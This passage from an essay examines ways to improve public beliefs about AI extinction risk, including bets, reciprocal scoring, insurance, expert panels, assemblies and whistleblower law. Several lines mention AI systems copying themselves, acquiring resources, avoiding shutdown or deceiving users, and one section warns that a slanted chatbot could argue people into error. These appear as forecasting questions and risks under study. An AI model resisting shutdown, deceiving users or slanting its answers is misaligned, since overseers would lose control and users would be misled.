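| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | 38% | 48% |
| Cancer problem and a similar one, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
| The same problems, in numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Four cards, abstract rule | 19% | 14% |
| Four cards, everyday rule | 59% | 62% |

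Only the improvement on the puzzles was statistically significant. In another task, an arbitrary number swayed students' estimates equally strongly at both levels of pay. Experimental economists and Harvard students had predicted that the higher payment would improve performance by about 25%.

In the puzzles, unlike the other tasks, anyone who distrusts the tempting answer can quickly check it. In the cancer problem, an extra five minutes of thought may not help a person who doesn't know how to combine the three percentages. Judging whether people could control an AI far more capable than themselves is probably more like the cancer problem. Higher pay also didn't reduce wishful thinking under threat unless extra effort could make the evidence clearer.

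However, the students worked alone for about an hour, while a person with a month's income at stake in ordinary life could take a course or ask an expert. The students also had no reason to want the ball to cost 10 shillings, so the experiment shows how a larger stake affects effort but provides little evidence about the pleasant beliefs Caplan writes about.

### Betting on the end of the world

A bet gives a person something to lose by being wrong, but someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. In 2017 Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved this by having the optimist pay first. Under the terms in Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth.

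The terms show how worried someone has to be to gain from this. Suppose that to Yudkowsky $100 in 2017 was worth as much as $129 in 2030, which is what it would grow to at 2% a year after inflation. If *p* is the probability that AI ends the world in time, he expects to repay $200 × (1 − *p*). The bet is good for him if

129 > 200 × (1 − *p*),

or if *p* is above about 35%. Someone who put the risk at 10%, which is already alarming, should refuse.

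Better odds would not help much. To attract someone who believes the risk is 10%, Caplan would have to accept a repayment of no more than about $144. He would earn less than 3% a year, hardly more than a safe investment would pay, and he would have to trust a pessimist to keep the money available for 13 years. Bets like this can identify people who expect imminent doom, but they can't distinguish someone who believes the risk is 1% from someone who believes it is 10%.

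Bets don't measure extreme beliefs cleanly. In the bet between Yudkowsky and Caplan, someone who could otherwise borrow only at 8% above inflation would gain by taking Yudkowsky's side even if they thought AI was harmless, because it is a cheap loan. Caplan regards it as mainly a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%. According to the terms, Yudkowsky also hoped to use Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets to save the world.

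Nobody else took the same bet for nine years, until Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he had paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 in 2030. With less than four years to go, the bet is worthwhile for Colbourn only if he puts the risk at about 46% or more. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger wager, to be settled at the end of 2027. The sceptic in that bet, who put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million, paid the money up front to PauseAI, a group campaigning to halt AI development, which is a better use of the money for a pessimist than personal spending.

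Few of the people who worry about AI think the world will probably end before 2030. For someone who puts the risk at 10% this century, borrowing heavily to enjoy their final years would be a mistake. But Caplan treats the failure to borrow this way as a sign that people who predict doom are insincere.

Prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same difficulty. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100 should cost about the same as a safe bond that pays $1 in 2100, whatever traders think of the risk, because both pay out only if humanity survives. Markets are better suited to smaller disasters. Experts and superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought that if AI ever causes an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage, there is an even chance that it will do so by 2035. That is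 soon enough for traders to care about being right.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters without waiting for the outcome. Organisers recruit people with good forecasting records, divide them into separate groups, and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. If she expects the other group to work hard and judge well, her best guess of their median is also her best guess of the truth.

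Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested whether this works as well as paying for real accuracy. They asked 1,284 people to forecast things like oil prices and Covid-19 cases less than four weeks ahead. One randomly chosen group competed for $100 prizes for being closest to what happened, and another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. A third group was told that a lottery would decide the prizes.

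On the main measure, the two competing groups were almost equally accurate, and both beat the lottery group by just under a fifth of a standard deviation. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, the group scored against real outcomes did slightly better. This is good evidence that predicting a skilled panel can motivate people as well as predicting the world does.

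The method can fail when the panel is wrong. A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at 10% but expects the panel to say 1% will earn most by answering 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody has reason to expect a bias from forecasters with strong records. That is reasonable for oil prices, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, and superforecasters have recently underestimated AI progress.

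Forecasters might also keep quiet about evidence that the other team hasn't seen. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding the evidence, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Laziness is harder to prevent. If everybody expects everybody else to answer zero without thinking, answering zero wins the prize. Karger and colleagues show that this can't last if the forecasters know that at least one of them always does the work and they expect careful work to lead to the same answer. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance, so organisers have to keep the teams anonymous.

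In their 2022 paper on existential risk, Karger and colleagues argue that such methods would be worth using even if they improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. Over longer periods, reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting the panel's answer, but someone still has to check that answer against the truth.

### Making companies pay for the harm they risk

Liability law and insurance can give companies a financial reason to estimate dangers accurately, at least when someone can still sue after the disaster. That reason is weaker when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would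 be worth $500 million a year to society and $50 million a year to the company.

If the law required insurance for the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $1 billion, and the precaution would save the company half of that. The insurer would also want to know whether the precaution worked, because it could lose money by charging too little or lose customers by charging too much.

That benefit disappears if the insurer can't tell careful companies from careless ones. A company that pays the same premium either way, and no longer bears the damage itself, has less reason to be careful than before. Economists call this moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout thinks this is most likely if the law requires the few leading AI developers to insure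 specifically against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer they own together. The developers would then pay for each other's accidents, so they would have a reason to watch each other. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

Insurers, however, have been reducing their coverage of AI risk. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked American state regulators to let them exclude AI-related damage from general liability policies, and that the regulators approved more than 80% of the requests.

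The reason may be that AI failures would cluster. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year and almost never more than $130 million. If all the clients depend on one AI model that fails for everyone at once, the insurer pays $10 billion about one year in 100 and nothing in the others. The average is the same, but the $10 billion year could bankrupt the insurer. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and identified this dependence on a few underlying models as the one new obstacle to insuring AI.

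Governments have dealt with similar problems before. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the United States made nuclear operators liable for accidents regardless of fault, had insurers pool the risk, and provided federal backing. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recounts how a federal guarantee brought insurers back to terrorism cover after they withdrew following the attacks of 11 September 2001. But a guarantee moves the largest losses to taxpayers, who don't set premiums, so it weakens insurers' incentive to price the disasters that matter most here.

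Insurers can't price extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. The public could learn something about the risk of extinction from premiums for smaller disasters, but only if the two had similar causes. A power cut caused by a faulty AI system, for example, is little evidence of whether a more capable system would resist being switched off.

### Cheaper and more useful information

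A selfish citizen won't spend even a minute reading about AI risk, so better reports will reach her only through the news and other people. These reports can still improve what she hears, because journalists and officials read them as part of their jobs.

Trusted expert panels work in this way. The United Nations has set up an independent scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. It published a preliminary report in July and will publish its first full report in 2027 (UN, 2026). The panel warns that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. The panel could help most where people are uninformed and not yet attached to a side. Kahan's research suggests that once people are attached to a side, they will accept the panel's members as experts only if they like the conclusions. A panel that everyone trusted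 would carry a different danger, because everyone would also believe its mistakes.

Another approach is to find early signs that should change people's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 attempt. Eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks looking for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring their views closer together. The typical worried participant began with a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and ended with 20%. The typical sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found should close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

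That question was whether independent testers would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director said that such a finding would raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. They would be ten times as worried. But they gave the finding only about a 1% chance. If their beliefs are consistent, its absence should lower their estimate to *x*, where

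0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x*,

which makes *x* about 0.09%. The sceptics therefore expected to learn almost nothing from the question, even though one of the two answers would change their minds a great deal.

The example also shows that the sceptics had not made up their minds for good. They distrusted long theoretical arguments but said they would respond to a real demonstration. However, people can promise to change their minds and then find reasons not to, so the sceptics' written estimates will be most useful if someone revisits them in 2030.

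Choosing better questions could make forecasting more informative without new evidence about AI. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, researchers interviewed 24 experts and superforecasters about what would change their estimates of extinction risk, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then judged how much they would learn from the answer to each. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

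One of the better questions is whether, by 2030, AI systems will take away something important from a large part of a country's population, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of people for more than a year. The forecasters expected to learn 3.55% as much from the answer as from being told whether AI would cause extinction. For the best of the popular questions, the figure was 0.28%. Even the better early signs are therefore weak evidence about the end of the century, and people can disagree about what they mean. A commenter pointed out that a frightening incident would be evidence that AI is dangerous but might also make people act in time, which would lower the risk.

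AI systems can further reduce the effort of becoming informed, by explaining the arguments in minutes and answering a person's particular objections. In a 2024 experiment by the psychologists Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with an AI system. Their confidence in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This suggests that evidence can change even beliefs that people seem to hold out of loyalty, if it addresses the reasons they give for them.

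But the researchers told the system to argue against whichever theory a participant named. An equally persuasive system could argue people into an error. The companies that make these systems have an interest in what the public thinks of AI, whether they want it to seem safe or impressively powerful. A slight slant in one popular system would also reach all its users, producing a shared error that averaging can't remove. Comparing answers from several companies' systems would reveal a slant found in only one of them, but not a slant they all share because it suits the industry.

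### Giving people a real say

A citizen who sits on a small assembly has far more influence than a voter in an election. Suppose 101 people chosen by lot must decide between two AI policies, and the better one would lower the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $1,000 to each member. If the other 100 are each equally likely to vote either way, they will split evenly about 8% of the time, so a correct vote is worth $80 to the member. If the government follows only a quarter of such recommendations, the vote is worth $20, which is about the value of an hour of unpaid time and thousands of times the ordinary citizen's stake of 0.18 cents.

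Assemblies also make information easier to get, because organisers provide experts and set aside time to listen to them. Members have to explain themselves to each other, which Friedman thought was the real reason people on small committees would study harder.

Robbett and Matthews's first experiment is still the best evidence for the effect of decisiveness. However, they found no such effect when they asked about Covid-19, and nobody in either experiment took part in an assembly.

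Public deliberations about AI have mostly been about what people want rather than what is true. In 2024 Belgium invited 60 randomly chosen residents to spend three weekends discussing the future of AI in Europe. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Majorities in all four countries thought, for example, that it was acceptable for a chatbot to use a user's past conversations as long as the user knew. Such results can guide policy, but preferences can't be checked against the facts, so neither exercise can show whether deliberation makes beliefs about danger more accurate.

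An assembly could also make its members' beliefs about AI risk less accurate. Four in ten people changed their estimate of AI risk after one evening with Nate Soares, and an assembly's organisers choose the speakers for several days. Asking opposing sides to agree on the list of witnesses would make a slanted selection less likely. Even a well-run assembly informs only its members directly, and the rest of the public will benefit only if they hear about its conclusions and trust them.

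### Making it easier to disagree with one's friends

People can feel drawn to a belief because others would punish them for rejecting it. Answering anonymously removes that threat, at least during the survey, but people can still enjoy thinking of themselves as clear-headed sceptics or as having seen the danger early. Anonymity may also make people less careful, because they will never have to defend their estimates. Forecasters could avoid this by first giving their estimates privately and then explaining them under their own names.

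Another remedy is for people to hear evidence from someone on their own side. The climate researcher Matthew Goldberg and his colleagues tested this by running online videos about climate change for a month in two American congressional districts. The speakers included a retired Air Force general, an evangelical climate scientist and the former Republican congressman Bob Inglis. Republicans in those districts became several percentage points more likely to accept that climate change was happening and harmful. This is unusually good evidence because the researchers tested the videos outside the laboratory, on a belief that already divided the parties.

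A trusted messenger can make any message more persuasive, though, whether or not it is true. For AI, the safest way to use trusted messengers would be to have people from different camps present the points they agree on. This would be easier now, while both parties are still divided internally about AI.

Communities can also make it respectable to change one's mind. Forecasting tournaments do this by scoring estimates, so a person who keeps an outdated estimate scores worse than someone who revises it. In one year, superforecasters' estimates of AI's importance rose about twice as much as experts' did, which is consistent with scoring encouraging people to revise. But organisers pick superforecasters partly because they already revise their estimates readily, so the comparison doesn't show that scoring creates this habit.

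Some people may also find it harder than others to change their minds. A commenter on the 2023 collaboration argued that AI safety experts, if they are right, are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster could raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% with little embarrassment. But someone who has publicly mocked the danger for years can find it hard to raise their estimate.

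The participants seemed to know how much other people influence their beliefs. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, for both sides, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about AI over time. This could be a sensible way to learn from people who follow the evidence closely, or it could mean that each side is waiting until its peers make changing one's mind acceptable. In either case, a few respected people who publicly revised their estimates, and explained which evidence had persuaded them, would probably influence many others.

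### Protecting and checking insiders

Employees of AI companies see evidence that outsiders don't, and they can lose their jobs for talking about it. Legal protection for employees who report dangers can make everyone else's beliefs more accurate, though it does little to improve the employees' own.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees for warning the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic danger. This means a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. But the act covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage such risks,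 so it may not help an engineer who comes across a danger by chance. In the European Union, the general law protecting whistleblowers has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but a system can be dangerous without breaking any law.

The threat of losing money can silence people as effectively as the threat of dismissal. In its exit documents, OpenAI used to threaten departing employees with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. It dropped these terms in May 2024.

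A whole company may sincerely misread the evidence, and outside review addresses that problem. Reviewers whose careers don't depend on the product have less reason to share the company's hopes. They are most useful if someone can act on what they find. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order developers to restrict or withdraw general-purpose AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

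Review may also make employees more likely to ignore bad news. In the earlier illustration of Bénabou's theory, a worker in a realistic group was $5 worse off if she ignored bad news, because she later lost $20 through her own work. If reviewers stopped half of all dangerous projects before they did any damage, her expected later loss would fall to $10, and ignoring the news would leave her $5 better off. Review could therefore make the company's decisions safer but its staff's beliefs less accurate.

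Companies can also stop paying people to approve releases. The employee who adds 0.001% to the risk of extinction bears a selfish cost of about $100, so a $50,000 bonus for launching on time is worth 500 times as much to her as avoiding that risk. Paying a fixed salary to those who decide whether a system is safe would remove this temptation, but they would still have their shares, their friendships with colleagues and their wish to see the project succeed. Removing the bonus also may not make their beliefs accurate, since the bankers who bought houses at the height of the boom misjudged the market without being paid to.

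### Which remedies could researchers test now?

The evidence varies widely in quality. Randomised experiments using questions with objectively correct answers have tested reciprocal scoring and very large payments. Reciprocal scoring made people more accurate, but the payments mostly didn't. Experiments have also tested messengers from one's own side and AI advice, but in those the researchers had decided in advance which way beliefs ought to move. The case for assemblies, insurance and whistleblower protection rests mainly on reasoning and on examples from other fields.

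| Remedy | Main gap in the evidence | Test on AI beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Larger payments | Hour-long tasks with no appealing wrong answer | Pay for forecasts of AI safety tests and allow weeks for study |
| Reciprocal scoring | Questions settled within a month | Use panels chosen in different ways and see whether their answers agree |
| Early indicators | People's predictions of their own reactions | Question the same people again once the answers are known |
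| AI advice | Systems told which side to take | Give people systems with opposite slants and see who notices |
| Citizens' assemblies | Questions about values | Give only some groups a real say |
| Messengers from one's own side | No check on whether a false message works equally well | Have them present both sound and flawed arguments |

Researchers can test whether a remedy makes people's beliefs respond to evidence, but not whether it brings their estimates closer to the true risk of extinction, because nobody knows that risk. AI companies and independent testers regularly publish new results, such as how often a new system deceives its users. A researcher could ask people to predict those results before publication, show them evidence of varying quality, and score their predictions a few weeks later. To follow the true risk, people's estimates need to rise after sound evidence of danger,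 fall after sound evidence of safety, and hardly move after a flawed argument.

Decisiveness would be the most valuable factor to test this way, because it is central to the comparison with voters and nobody has tested it on questions about AI. Researchers could give several hundred people the same reading and the same question about AI policy, and tell a randomly chosen half, truthfully, that their small group's recommendation will go to a legislator who has promised to respond to it. If 60% of the people with this influence rejected a flawed argument, compared with 50% of the others, an experiment with 400 people in each half would detect the difference about four times out of five. A real study would need more people, because answers from members of the same group are not independent.

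California's act protects employees who assess catastrophic risks and leaves out many of their colleagues in the same companies, so researchers can compare the two groups even though they can't assign legal protection at random. An anonymous annual survey could ask both groups how dangerous they think their employer's systems are and whether they would feel safe saying so. If the protected employees became more willing to speak while their private estimates stayed the same, the law would be changing what people say about the risk but not what they believe.
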